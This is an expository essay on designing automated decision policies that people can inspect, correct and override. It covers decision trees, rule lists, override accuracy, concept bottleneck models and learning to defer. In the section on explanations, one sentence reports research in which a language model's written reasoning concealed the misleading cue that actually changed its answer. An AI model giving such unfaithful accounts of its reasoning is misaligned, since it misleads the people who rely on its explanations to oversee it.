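# Designing automated decision rules that people can inspect and override

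## How rule-based decisions are made and what an override changes

Banks, welfare offices, courts and hospitals make many of their decisions with the help of a decision policy, which is a fixed procedure that maps the facts of a case to a decision. The policy may be a page of eligibility rules, a checklist with points, or a flowchart that a computer follows. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Union's data protection supervisor, counts systems that run on predefined rules as automated decision-making, alongside systems that learn from data. Many organisations also let a person override the policy, which means replacing its decision in one case with a different one. To do this sensibly, the person has to see how the policy reached its decision, and some forms of policy make this much easier than others.

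### Trees, rule lists and points

A hypothetical city office decides 1,000 applications for a hardship grant using a decision tree, a policy that applies one question at a time and follows the answers to a decision. The first question is whether household income is above a ceiling. If it is, the office refuses the application. If not, the second question is whether children live at home, and if they do, the office pays. If not, the third question is whether the applicant has held a steady job for the past year. The office refuses applicants who have and pays the rest. Each end point of the tree is a leaf, which holds the decision for every case that reaches it. The path is the sequence of questions and answers that leads a case to its leaf.

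| Leaf | Path | Decision | Cases | Wrong decisions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | income above the ceiling | refuse | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| B | income below, children at home | grant | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| C | income below, no children, steady job | refuse | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| D | income below, no children, no steady job | grant | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The tree gets 865 decisions right and 135 wrong, an accuracy of 86.5%. A decision is wrong if a panel with all the facts and plenty of time would have decided otherwise. Real offices seldom have such a panel, so they often cannot know which decisions were wrong. *Optimal Prescriptive Trees* (Bertsimas, Dunn and Mundru, 2019) describes trees whose leaves prescribe an action, such as a drug. Among the main difficulties it lists is that the data show only what happened after the treatment a patient received, so the results of alternative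 treatments are unknown. Similarly, an office that refuses a grant never sees what effect the money would have had.

The same policy can be written as a rule list, an ordered set of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits decides the case: if income is above the ceiling, refuse; else if children live at home, grant; else if the applicant has a steady job, refuse; else grant. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, note that every rule list is a decision tree and that every tree has an equivalent rule list. They also give a real rule list that a computer learned from criminal records. It predicts that a person will reoffend within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20; else if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; else if the person has more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts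 no. A man of 19 with five prior offences fits both the first rule and the third, but the first decides his case, so his lawyer can see that his record played no part in the prediction.

A points score assigns a small whole number to each fact, adds up those that apply, and bases the decision on whether the total reaches a cut-off. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey of methods for building and checking models, describe such scores as especially common in credit and healthcare. The grant policy can also be written this way: 3 points for income below the ceiling, 2 for children at home, 1 for having no steady job, and a grant for 4 points or more. The results match the tree in every case, but officials read a refusal differently. A childless applicant with a low income and a steady job has 3 points, one short of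 a grant, and would have qualified with either a child at home or no steady job. In the tree, the same applicant's path to leaf C ends with the job question, so an official who reads the path will probably check the job and think no further about children.

Trouble starts when two rules fit one case and point to different decisions. Suppose the office had written its rules as a loose collection, among them "refuse if income is above the ceiling" and "grant if children live at home". A family above the ceiling fits both. The standards body OMG, in version 1.5 of its *Decision Model and Notation*, a standard for writing decision tables, sets out several ways to settle the matter:

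- *Unique*, the default, forbids overlapping rules, so the office would have to rewrite one of the two.
- *Any* allows overlap only where the matching rules give the same result, which these do not.
- *Priority* ranks the results. If "grant" outranks "refuse", the family gets the money, wherever the two rules stand in the table.
- *First* takes the first matching rule in order, so the family's fate depends on which line somebody put higher up.

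OMG acknowledges that first-match tables are common but says they are "not considered good practice", because their meaning depends on the order of the rules and people find them hard to check by hand. This is a serious problem in a table of eighty rules, but less so in a list of three or four, which a reader can keep in mind all at once. Even in a short list, though, a new rule near the top can take over cases that used to reach a later one, and whoever adds it may not notice. Some methods combine conflicting rules instead of choosing between them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes one such method, RuleFit, which adds up weighted rules. One patient can trigger several rules that push the result in opposite directions, which makes it harder to trace than the result of a simple tree.

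The least inspectable models have steps that an outsider cannot read, either because there are too many or because the owner keeps them secret. COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, is secret, and Angelino and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can determine the reason for any particular prediction. Software can generate an explanation for such a model afterwards, such as a list of the facts that weighed most, but Vidal and Ferry warn that these explanations can be misleading or unstable. An official who overrides a decision because of such an explanation may be disagreeing with the explanation and not with the model. The accuracy an organisation loses by insisting on a readable policy depends on the task. On records from Broward County, Florida, the rule lists were about as accurate as COMPAS. Vidal and Ferry report that on complex prediction tasks, single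 decision trees rarely compete with large collections of trees, which no official could read through.

### Four ways to intervene

An official in the grant office who doubts a result can correct the input or override the decision, and the office can change the rule or stop the system. Suppose an applicant at leaf A has an income of 31,000 on file, but her payslips add up to 13,000. The official can correct the figure and run the tree again. This input correction sends her down another path, but the policy still determines the outcome. Suppose instead that the figure is right, but most of it was a one-off insurance payment that went straight to her creditors. The tree has no question about such payments, so the official can override the refusal and give her a grant without changing the rule for anyone else. If such payments turn up often, the office can change the rule, perhaps by adding an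 exception to the income rule. Applicants above the ceiling would then be asked a further question, and similar cases would receive a grant in future. In a rule list, the exception has to come above the income rule, because an applicant whom the income rule refuses never reaches the rules below it. If the income records turn out to be corrupt for everybody, the office can stop the system.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses an office coffee machine to distinguish a single intervention from a lasting change. Someone who turns the knob for more water changes one cup, and the next person still gets the usual mixture. If the turn changed every later cup, it would be a reconfiguration. When nearly everyone turns the knob, somebody should reconfigure the machine. Stopping the system is cruder than either. Herrmann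 gives the example of a truck driver who switches off a brake assistant because it brakes needlessly near motorway entrances, then forgets to switch it back on.

Herrmann also ranks interventions by mental effort. Rejecting or changing one decision ranks low, altering the data or thresholds for the current case ranks higher, and altering rules for future cases ranks higher still. The ranking is based on a theory of how people plan their actions, not on measurements. In a grant office, part of the order may well be reversed, because retyping an income takes only a minute, while a defensible override requires a reason.

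Different people are often responsible for the four interventions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who corrects one patient's report on the spot and a system designer who monitors performance over many cases and eventually retrains the model. An office should also count the interventions separately. If it logs input corrections as overrides, the override rate (the share of all cases in which a person replaces the policy's decision) will look high, and the office will blame the tree for data-entry mistakes.

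A person initiates an override, whereas in a referral the policy itself hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. Technical papers call this "deferral", and the recipient is not always human. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) describes trees trained to pass complicated cases to an accurate but unreadable model. Overriding a decision differs from handling a referred case because the person must notice an error that nothing has flagged. EDPS lists the belief that hard cases will arrive flagged among the common false assumptions about automation, since a system without an explicit mechanism for handing cases over may carry on even when it is highly uncertain. In its example, a welfare system should alert an official when income records conflict with the income an applicant declared, but someone has to build in that alert.

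Forms of human oversight also differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate, where no decision takes effect until someone approves it, from a switch, where every decision takes effect unless someone vetoes it. If the only official in the grant office is ill for a week, that week's applicants have to wait under a gate, while under a switch their decisions go out with all errors uncorrected.

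### What overrides do to accuracy

For yes-or-no decisions the effect of overrides is simple arithmetic. Replacing a decision means flipping it, so each override does one of two things: it corrects an error, or it spoils a decision that was right. Call the share of overrides in which the person was right and the policy wrong the override accuracy. Out of *N* cases with override rate *r* and override accuracy *a*, the person corrects *N* × *r* × *a* decisions and spoils *N* × *r* × (1 − *a*). Subtracting the spoiled from the corrected and dividing by *N* gives

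change in accuracy = *r* × (2*a* − 1),

or in words, the override rate times (2 × override accuracy − 1).

If the officials override 100 of the 1,000 grant decisions and 60 of the overrides are right, they correct 60 errors and introduce 40 new ones, so accuracy rises from 86.5% to 88.5%. If only 40 are right, accuracy falls to 84.5%. Overrides improve accuracy only when more than half of them are right, however good or bad the policy is.

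Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right, which is hard to achieve because errors are scarce. An official who overrode 100 of the 1,000 decisions at random would correct 13.5 on average and spoil 86.5, lowering accuracy by 7.3 points. To break even, the official has to find errors nearly four times as often as chance would. Knowing which leaf is weakest is not enough, because overriding all 100 cases at leaf D, the worst of the four, would correct 40 decisions and spoil 60. The official needs to know something about the individual applicant that the path does not contain. The number of overrides also matters. Because there are only 135 errors, anyone who overrides more than 270 decisions will be wrong more often than right and will lower accuracy, however skilled they are.

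*When Does Test-Time Physical Diagnosis Pay?* (2026) gives real counts for overrides made by automated rules rather than people. A baseline program picked one of two candidates in each of 720 decisions. A narrow rule changed 28 of the picks, all correctly, and accuracy rose from 0.91 to 0.95. The formula gives the same gain, 3.9 points, because the rule changed 3.9% of the picks and every change was right. The narrow rule used information available only after the chosen action had run, which no official has when deciding. A broader rule replaced 234 of 1,440 decisions and turned 188 of them from right to wrong. Even if the other 46 were all corrections, accuracy would have fallen by almost 10 points.

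People's overrides can also make decisions less accurate. In a lie-detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants who saw the predictions of a model with an accuracy of 0.90 reached only 0.76. They would have scored about 0.89 if they had accepted every prediction. Because the verdicts were true-or-false, a loss of 13 points means that participants departed from the model in at least 13% of cases, and in more if some of the departures were right. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that, on most of the evidence, letting people override algorithms does not improve outcomes. Permission to override allows the override rate to rise above zero but does not increase override accuracy, so outcomes need not improve.

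Accuracy counts all errors equally, but a grant office should not. Suppose the office considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful payment. If officials turn 100 refusals into grants and only 40 of these overrides are right, accuracy falls by 2 points. But the overrides remove 120 units of harm and add only 60, so the applicants and the city are better off overall. With these weights, overriding refusals reduces total harm if more than a quarter of the overrides are right. At leaf C, 30% of the refusals are wrong, so the office should change the rule to grant every application there rather than make 150 separate overrides. Angelino and colleagues say their own rule lists, which only predict, are unfit for making policy as they stand, partly because they leave out costs.

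The formula also leaves out time. Gaube and colleagues count effort and delay among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible. To find 100 decisions worth overriding, officials must read many more than 100 files. Reading all 1,000 at twenty minutes each takes over 330 hours, while people who need the money wait.

Finally, the formula assigns no value to a review that ends in agreement. Baum and Laux observe that a supervisor who watches and rightly leaves a decision alone has not been idle, because they would have corrected a bad one. The applicant may value the review for a different reason. If an official reads her file, hears about the insurance payment and still refuses, the policy's accuracy is unchanged, but she has been able to tell someone something the form did not cover.

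## Decision trees whose steps a reviewer can check and correct

An official reviewing a refusal only has to read the path that the case took through the tree, because no other rule could have decided it. The check is quick if the path is short and she can verify each answer from the file. She can check the answer to "has the applicant held a steady job for the past year?" against payslips, but she can do little to check "is the employment stability index above 0.62?", even though both are yes-or-no questions.

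The tree should also allow "unknown" as an answer. If a file contains no employment records and the job question permits only yes or no, the software has to guess, and the guess looks like any other answer on the path. An "unknown" branch lets the office request the records before it decides.

### Keeping the tree small

The usual way to keep a tree small is to charge for each leaf. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, give each tree the score

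*R* = share of cases decided wrongly + λ × number of leaves

and search for the tree with the lowest score. The designer chooses λ. *MurTree* (2020) traces this kind of score to the 1984 work that introduced CART, a standard program for building trees.

With λ = 0.01, the grant office's tree scores 0.135 for its errors plus 0.04 for its four leaves, or 0.175. Without the job question, leaves C and D would merge into one leaf with 250 applicants. The office would do best to refuse them all, which would make 105 errors, compared with 85 for the two separate leaves. The smaller tree scores 0.155 + 0.03 = 0.185, so the job question stays. If λ were 0.03, the smaller tree would have the lower score, 0.245 compared with 0.255.

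The penalty also keeps rare circumstances out of the tree. Suppose 8 of the 1,000 applicants were above the income ceiling only because of a one-off insurance payment. A question about such payments could prevent at most 8 errors, which would lower the score by at most 0.008, while the extra leaf would add 0.01. Officials will have to override the tree for these applicants.

Finding the best tree takes a lot of computing because there are so many possible trees. With ten yes-or-no facts, there are about 5 million trees up to three questions deep and about 9 × 10²⁰ up to four. CART and similar programs choose one question at a time from the top and never go back, so a poor first question can mean the tree needs many more questions. Hu and colleagues instead search all trees, using mathematical bounds to rule out most of them without checking each one. According to *Fast Sparse Decision Tree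 Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), most exact methods limit the depth instead, which takes much less computing, although nobody knows the right depth in advance.

How small a tree should be depends on the reader. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites a limit of seven items, plus or minus two, that people can handle at once. A tree can also be too simple for its task. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, built models of when doctors order brain scans for patients who may have Alzheimer's disease, and asked five UK clinicians to score how well they understood each one. A plain tree scored 9.3 out of 10, a tree that adapts to the patient's history 8.3, and a neural network 0.3. But given one visit with a scan and one without, the plain tree identified the visit with the scan 53% of the time, hardly better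 than guessing, compared with 62% for the adaptive tree. The clinicians rated their own understanding and did not have to find any errors.

### Paths and after-the-fact explanations

The path through a decision tree is a complete account of how the tree got from the answers to the decision, because the software did nothing else. Rudin argues that when a second program explains an opaque model, its explanation must be wrong in some cases, since an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a reviewer looking at a single case cannot tell which group it belongs to.

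An explanation can also match a model's results but give the wrong reasons for them. Age and criminal record correlate with race in American arrest data, so an explanation program could report that a model predicts an arrest because the person is black, even if the model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, the secret reoffending score, when it built a simple approximation that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Asking a language model to write out its reasons is no safer. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) cites research in which a misleading cue changed a model's answer, and the model's written reasoning supported the new answer without mentioning the cue.

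Reviewers can also see what a readable policy leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge with a readable tree would see the omission and could consider the charge separately. Short paths also reduce the chance of typing errors. COMPAS requires more than 130 facts, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a path with three questions.

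*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that paths often include conditions that made no difference to the decision, even in optimal sparse trees. The grant office's tree has two of them. The path to leaf C is "income below the ceiling, no children, steady job", but the income condition is redundant because the office refuses childless applicants with steady jobs at any income. On the path to leaf D, the answer about children is redundant because the office pays low-income applicants without steady jobs whether or not they have children. Checking the income of an applicant at leaf C wastes an official's time unless another answer is also wrong. The programs that Izza and colleagues wrote find such conditions almost instantly, so an interface could easily grey them out.

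### SemTree: correcting one answer and running the tree again

The path does not explain where the answers came from. In the grant office they come from forms and payroll records, but when the facts are buried in an advertisement or a letter, somebody has to read the text. In SemTree, a system from October 2026, a language model reads it. The system stores the questions, the answers and the tree separately, and works in five steps:

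1. Rule experts or a language model write a pool of questions, each with criteria for answering yes, no or unknown.
2. A second model, the answering model, answers them for past cases whose correct decisions are known, and gives a probability for each option.
3. A program builds a tree from those answers. At each point it picks the question that best separates cases with different correct decisions, within limits on the depth of the tree and the size of its leaves.
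4. For a new case, the answering model goes through the questions on one path, and the system records every answer with its probabilities.
5. A reviewer who disagrees with an answer selects the right one, copies the words that support it and saves. The system runs the tree again. If the new path contains a question that the model has not yet answered, the interface requests an answer.

The reviewer's change corrects an input. Because the parts are stored separately, a reviewer can reword an unclear question, correct a wrong answer, or change the branch that handles a combination of answers badly. The corrected answers can also be used to train the model that answers the questions, once the system has checked that the copied words appear in the text.

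Gao and colleagues demonstrate the process on Chinese shopping listings, using a policy on products that supposedly make people taller. Clause A of the policy prohibits explicit claims of height growth unless they concern children's development. Its tree has two questions: does the listing claim that the product increases height, and does the claim concern minors? One seller offered seaweed calcium as a "height-growth artifact". The model correctly answered yes to the first question. It also answered yes to the second, with a probability of only 0.51, although the listing mentions no child, teenager or age. The exemption therefore applied, and the system missed the violation. When the reviewer changes the second answer to no, the system flags the listing under clause A. The system had also wrongly flagged the listing under clause C, and that error remains until the reviewer corrects another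 answer.

Asking about the exemption separately greatly reduced false alarms. When the researchers asked the model about all of clause A in one question, it flagged 42 of 65 listings, 24 of them wrongly. With two questions, it flagged 20, 5 of them wrongly. Correct flags fell from 18 to 15, but total errors fell from 24 to 8. The calcium listing is one of the three violations that the single question caught and the tree missed, so the reviewer in the demonstration was correcting an error that the new question had introduced. The test used only 65 listings, all from the dataset's development portion, so the gain on new listings could be quite different.

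A larger test used ShARC, a collection of everyday rules with questions from people in various situations. The correct response to each question is yes, no, irrelevant, or a request for more information. On 8,276 cases, the tree was right 67.70% of the time and needed three questions on average. The same model was right 68.23% of the time when it gave the decision directly, so using readable steps led to about 44 more errors. Both methods were wrong in almost a third of cases, which would leave reviewers with many decisions to correct.

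In one ShARC case, the rule says that people who are new to tax credits need to order a claim form, and the user has said only where they live. The path has three questions:

- Does the scenario confirm a required condition? Unknown.
- Is the user's question about the rule's topic? Yes.
- Does the scenario state that the condition is not met? Unknown.

The system correctly responds that it needs more information. The third question is redundant because all its answers lead to the same response. Gao and colleagues found two such questions in this tree. The model had answered them in 1,786 test cases, and its answers never affected a decision. Anyone who reads the tree can see that these questions are redundant and delete them.

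A tree built for one model can fail badly with another. When JEV, the model from the main test, answered the questions in a tree fitted to a different, locally run model, accuracy was only 47.87%. The two models applied the same wording differently. On one question, the local model answered yes in 199 of 5,243 cases and never answered unknown, while JEV answered yes in 2,156 and unknown in 1,244. A new tree fitted to JEV's answers reached 64.39%. Adding questions based on its mistakes raised accuracy to 67.70%, correcting 975 decisions but making 701 correct ones wrong. An office that rents its model from a supplier should therefore retest the tree after every update, and probably rebuild it. Officials who had learned the old tree's weaknesses would then have to learn those of the new one.

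### Concept bottleneck models

The idea of correcting an intermediate answer and recalculating the result owes much to *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). The first part of a concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people have named in advance, such as bone spurs in a knee x-ray. The second part uses only those concepts to predict the result, such as the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can correct the model's prediction for that concept, and the second part recalculates the severity. The second part is usually a weighted sum or a small neural network, so a reviewer can't read a path through it as they could with a decision tree.

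On a severity scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A computer, not a radiologist, made these corrections by inserting the values on record, so every correction was right by definition. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that human studies are still needed. In one version, trained mainly to get the final grade right, the "bone spur" value no longer corresponded closely to bone spurs, and corrections made the grades slightly worse.

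Many later studies, including *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), also simulate the expert. They can still show what limits the benefit of corrections, since an expert who makes no mistakes gives the model its best chance of benefiting. One limit is effort. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that good results often require many corrections, and that correcting one concept should update related ones. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) notes that the benefit also depends on which concepts and cases people review. Its simulated reviewers start with the concepts most likely to change the prediction.

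Corrections cannot make up for bad training data. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models to recognise birds after flipping some of the concept labels at random. When every concept was corrected, accuracy was 99.8% for the model trained on clean labels but 53.1% for the one trained with 40% of the labels flipped. The clean model achieved 74.3% without any corrections. When they simulated an expert who makes mistakes, a few wrong corrections did little harm to models trained on clean data, but the others quickly got worse.

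Correcting a concept can make a model's predictions worse, even when the correction is accurate. Designers seldom name every concept that matters, so many models pass extra, unnamed information to the second part, which researchers call leakage. When a person corrects one concept, the unnamed information stays the same, and the second part may receive a combination that never occurred in training. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, using bird photographs and correcting 50 concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With an existing training method that prepares the model for a person who corrects everything, 91.2% of the orders had some point where predictions were worse on average than with no corrections. Their own method reduced this to 51.4%. The decline was usually slight, but a busy reviewer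 who corrects only three concepts may well stop at one of these points.

Researchers disagree about whether to remove the extra information, known as leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that accurate models need leakage when the named concepts are incomplete, and that it does no harm if corrections leave it intact and each concept's own information stays in one place. Verghese and colleagues prove that leakage can still do harm under conditions of this kind. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) suggests testing for leakage by correcting concepts to their true values. If a model responds badly, it has leakage, but it may have leakage even if it responds well.

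Decision trees with plain answers have no hidden channel, but a partial correction can still lead to the wrong leaf. Suppose a childless applicant has a low income and a steady job, but her file wrongly shows a high income and no job. The tree refuses her, which is also the correct decision on the true facts. If the official corrects only the income, she moves to leaf D and gets a grant she should not have. But the new path includes the job question, which gives the official a reason to check that answer too.

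### A readable tree for a power grid

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, replaced an opaque model with a decision tree. They trained a neural network to run a simulated grid of 14 substations by switching connections to relieve overloaded lines. Then they recorded its choices when lines were close to their limits and fitted a tree with 100 leaves to them. The tree selected the network's highest-ranked action in 78.3% of test states, so it would be wrong more than a fifth of the time if used to explain the network. It still controlled the grid better than the network did, keeping it running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials compared with 37. One likely reason is that the network was not fully trained and still chose partly at random.

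The first questions in the tree are about which equipment is connected to which busbar, a shared conductor inside a substation. Engineers think about switching in these terms, so they can easily follow the top of the tree. The longest path, however, has 18 questions. One leaf near the top covers 89.6% of the recorded examples and always prescribes the same switch, so an operator would usually read the same short path.

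The network relied mainly on how heavily each line was loaded, and the tree mainly on connections. Two states with the same connections but different loads can therefore reach the same leaf. In one trial, the tree briefly drove a line above 1.2 times its limit, although the grid kept running. Dmitruka and Freivalds connect this to the tree's determinism, since the same input always produces the same action and the tree may not distinguish small variations that matter. An operator who checked every answer on the path would have found nothing wrong, because the path probably did not include the fact that made the action dangerous. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend hard limits on actions, separate safety checks and a cautious fallback. No operators took part, so it is unknown whether an experienced one would have foreseen the overload. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina's *In Search of Trees* acknowledges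 that a small tree is not an option for some systems.

### Whether reviewers find the wrong answer

In another SemTree test, the tree sorted bank customers' messages into 77 topics. Of the first version's 553 wrong results, 542 had at least one wrong answer on the path. The researchers could identify these answers because they already knew each message's correct topic and could derive the correct answers from it, which a reviewer at work cannot do. After repairs, 3.44% of the answers on the paths were still wrong, so a reviewer would have to read about 29 answers to find one error.

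The repairs raised accuracy from 82.04% to 86.16%. About two-thirds of the gain came from changing the threshold for converting the model's scores into answers, which didn't require anyone to review cases. The rest came from rewording 14 questions and training the model on 83 corrected answers. Gao and colleagues report no test in which independent reviewers looked for errors.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people could adjust a model's concepts. In the first, twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a concept bottleneck model. In the second, 52 lay people played blackjack with advice from a model. Only 7 of the doctors and 23 of the players adjusted anything. The adjustments often made the concept values more accurate,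 but people's decisions did not improve significantly. Doctors who made adjustments diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the others, and a study of twelve people cannot detect so small a difference.

Of the doctors' 93 adjustments, only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Nearly half looked more like experiments than corrections, as when a doctor moved a slider partway to see how the model would respond. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models mostly weighed the concepts differently from their users. Among the blackjack players, adjusting concepts was associated with closer agreement with the model but not with significantly better moves, which the researchers interpret as a sign of excessive trust.

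The most encouraging result comes from players who had a deliberately weakened model. In one group, players who used sliders to adjust the model's concepts chose the right move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who had the sliders but did not use them. But the players decided whether to use the sliders, so the better players may have been more willing to try them.

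## Decision trees that refer some cases to a person

A reviewer of the bank-message tree would have had to read about 29 answers to find one error. An office can avoid much of this reading if the tree picks out the cases that a person should decide. Some leaves then hold "refer" instead of a decision, and the tree decides the remaining cases alone.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

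In 1970 C. K. Chow studied programs with a reject option, meaning they may decline to classify a case, and how their accuracy improves as they decline more. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, explain that this line of work gives every declined case the same penalty *c*, where an error has a penalty of 1, so the program should answer only if it is at least 1 − *c* sure. If the penalty for declining is a quarter of the penalty for an error, the program needs to be at least 75% sure. With that penalty, the grant office would refer everyone at leaves C and D to a person, because its tree is right for only 70% and 60% of applicants there.

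A fixed penalty for referral does not depend on who receives the case. Suppose the office's caseworkers would be wrong about 45% of the applicants at leaf D, while the tree is wrong about 40%. Referring those applicants would add errors, even though the tree's predictions for them are uncertain. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, in which a program learns when to hand over a case from both its own weaknesses and those of the person who will decide. In their example, a program is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the program should decide even when its prediction is uncertain. They prove that learning to defer reduces to the reject option when the person is equally reliable on every case.

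The same reasoning applies to fairness. If a doctor is biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should refer fewer of that group's cases to the doctor. Madras and colleagues tested their method with three simulated decision-makers, one accurate, one strongly biased and one inconsistent. The method adapted to their weaknesses, but the researchers had built those weaknesses in, and a real doctor's would be harder to discover.

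Mozannar and Sontag give the best possible rule for a single case:

refer if P(person is right) − cost of asking ≥ P(program is right).

They also show why an office should design the program with the person in mind. In their example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the program can only separate yes from no with a straight line. If the program is trained alone, it has to fit one line to both groups and probably fits neither well. If it is trained together with the referral rule, it can fit its line to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

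People can beat even a program that makes perfect use of its data because, as *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out, they may have information that the program lacks. A caseworker can get such information by phoning the employer or interviewing the applicant.

### Choosing which leaves to refer

Schwartz and colleagues apply the idea to whole leaves. For each leaf, they count the errors that its own decision would make. They then count the errors that the fallback, which handles referred cases, would make on the same cases, and add a penalty for each case referred. If the second total is smaller, they refer all the leaf's cases.

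Suppose the grant office's caseworkers, after interviewing applicants, would make 25, 25, 15 and 20 errors at leaves A to D. The office counts each referral as 0.15 of an error, so it will do up to six or seven reviews to prevent one error.

| Leaf | Cases | Tree's errors | Caseworkers' errors | Referral charge | Caseworkers' errors plus charge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 100 | keep |
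| B | 250 | 25 | 25 | 37.5 | 62.5 | keep |
| C | 150 | 45 | 15 | 22.5 | 37.5 | refer |
| D | 100 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | refer |

When the office refers the cases in leaves C and D to a person, total errors fall from 135 to 85. An applicant can also see which of her answers sent her case to a person, because the path to a referral leaf is as readable as any other. The path doesn't show why the tree does badly with people like her.

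At twenty minutes each, the 250 reviews take about 83 hours. If the caseworkers have time for only 150, the office must refer the leaves that prevent the most errors within that limit. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Here a leaf's weight is its number of cases, and its value is the number of errors that referring it prevents. Leaf C has 150 cases, and referring it prevents 30 errors. Leaf D has 100 cases, and referring it prevents 20. The office therefore refers only C, which leaves 105 errors. With time for 200 reviews, it would still refer only C and leave 50 reviews unused, because the method refers whole leaves.

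Adjusting the charge would not reliably produce this choice. Leaves C and D both prevent one error for every five reviews, so the office refers both if the charge is below 0.20 and neither if it is above. Schwartz and colleagues construct a dataset of seven cases in which no charge leads to the best choice for a limit of three referrals, which results in one extra error. In larger versions, the extra errors approach a quarter of all cases. On 13 real datasets, however, solving the knapsack problem exactly improved their overall accuracy score by less than 0.3 points on average. An office with a fixed number of caseworkers might as well solve it exactly, since that is easy for a tree with few leaves.

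### Building trees that can refer

The grant office started with a finished tree and then decided which leaves to refer. Schwartz and colleagues compare this approach with two that consider referral while building the tree:

- *CART-and-convert* grows an ordinary tree with CART and then applies the rule above to each leaf.
- *PI-CART* works like CART, but prefers questions that separate the cases where the fallback is informative from those where it is not.
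- *PI-Branches* searches all possible trees and gives each possible leaf the cheaper of the two options, with a further charge for every leaf.

They also prove a limit on how much the simple approach can lose. Let *e* be the error rate of the CART tree before any referrals, and *e*\* the lowest error rate of any tree of the permitted kind that never refers. If the fallback is equally accurate everywhere and the conversion step is exact, then at any given referral rate the converted tree's error rate exceeds the best achievable one by at most

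*e* × (1 − 2*e*\*).

If no better tree exists for the grant office, both rates are 0.135 and the limit is 0.135 × 0.73, or about 0.099. This guarantee is weak because it allows 99 extra errors per 1,000 applicants when the whole tree makes only 135. When *e* and *e*\* are equal, the limit is never more than one eighth. If the fallback is much better at some cases than others, the limit grows and may become useless. Caseworkers are probably uneven in this way, like the doctor with the melanomas.

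In practice the three methods performed almost equally well. Schwartz and colleagues ran them on 20 datasets on topics such as credit, disease and spam. They left five out of the averages: three artificial puzzles that methods like CART fail on, and two datasets on which PI-Branches ran out of memory. On the remaining 15, the methods' average accuracy across all referral rates differed by at most 0.6 points. The gaps on individual datasets were as large as 10.9 points, but these datasets were small and no method was consistently best.

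The more elaborate methods did clearly better on an artificial dataset where the fallback was always right in one half of the cases and guessed in the other. One fact showed which half a case belonged to but was unrelated to the correct answer, so ordinary CART gained nothing by splitting on it. Similarly, in a grant office, whether an applicant came to an interview may indicate little about her eligibility but a lot about how well a caseworker can judge it.

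High accuracy can require referring many cases. On the spam data, the fallback alone was right for 94.7% of messages. The tree and fallback together were right for 83.0% when the tree classified about 80% of the messages itself, 90.9% when it classified 54%, and 93.6% when it classified 31%. If people had been the fallback, they would have had to read more than two-thirds of the messages to reach 93.6%.

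Schwartz and colleagues also used such a tree in place of the small neural network in a concept bottleneck model. On bird photographs, a tree at most eight questions deep matched the network's accuracy while deciding 57% of the cases itself. Another program predicted the concepts from the photographs and could get them wrong, so a path through the tree could include a wrong description of a bird and still end at the right species.

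### Several trees in a row

A single tree may refer more cases than an office wants. In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) pass the referred cases to a second tree, which decides some and refers the rest to a third, and so on. Only cases that every tree refers reach the final fallback. In the grant office, a second tree for the 250 applicants at leaves C and D might use rent and debts, which matter little for the other 750.

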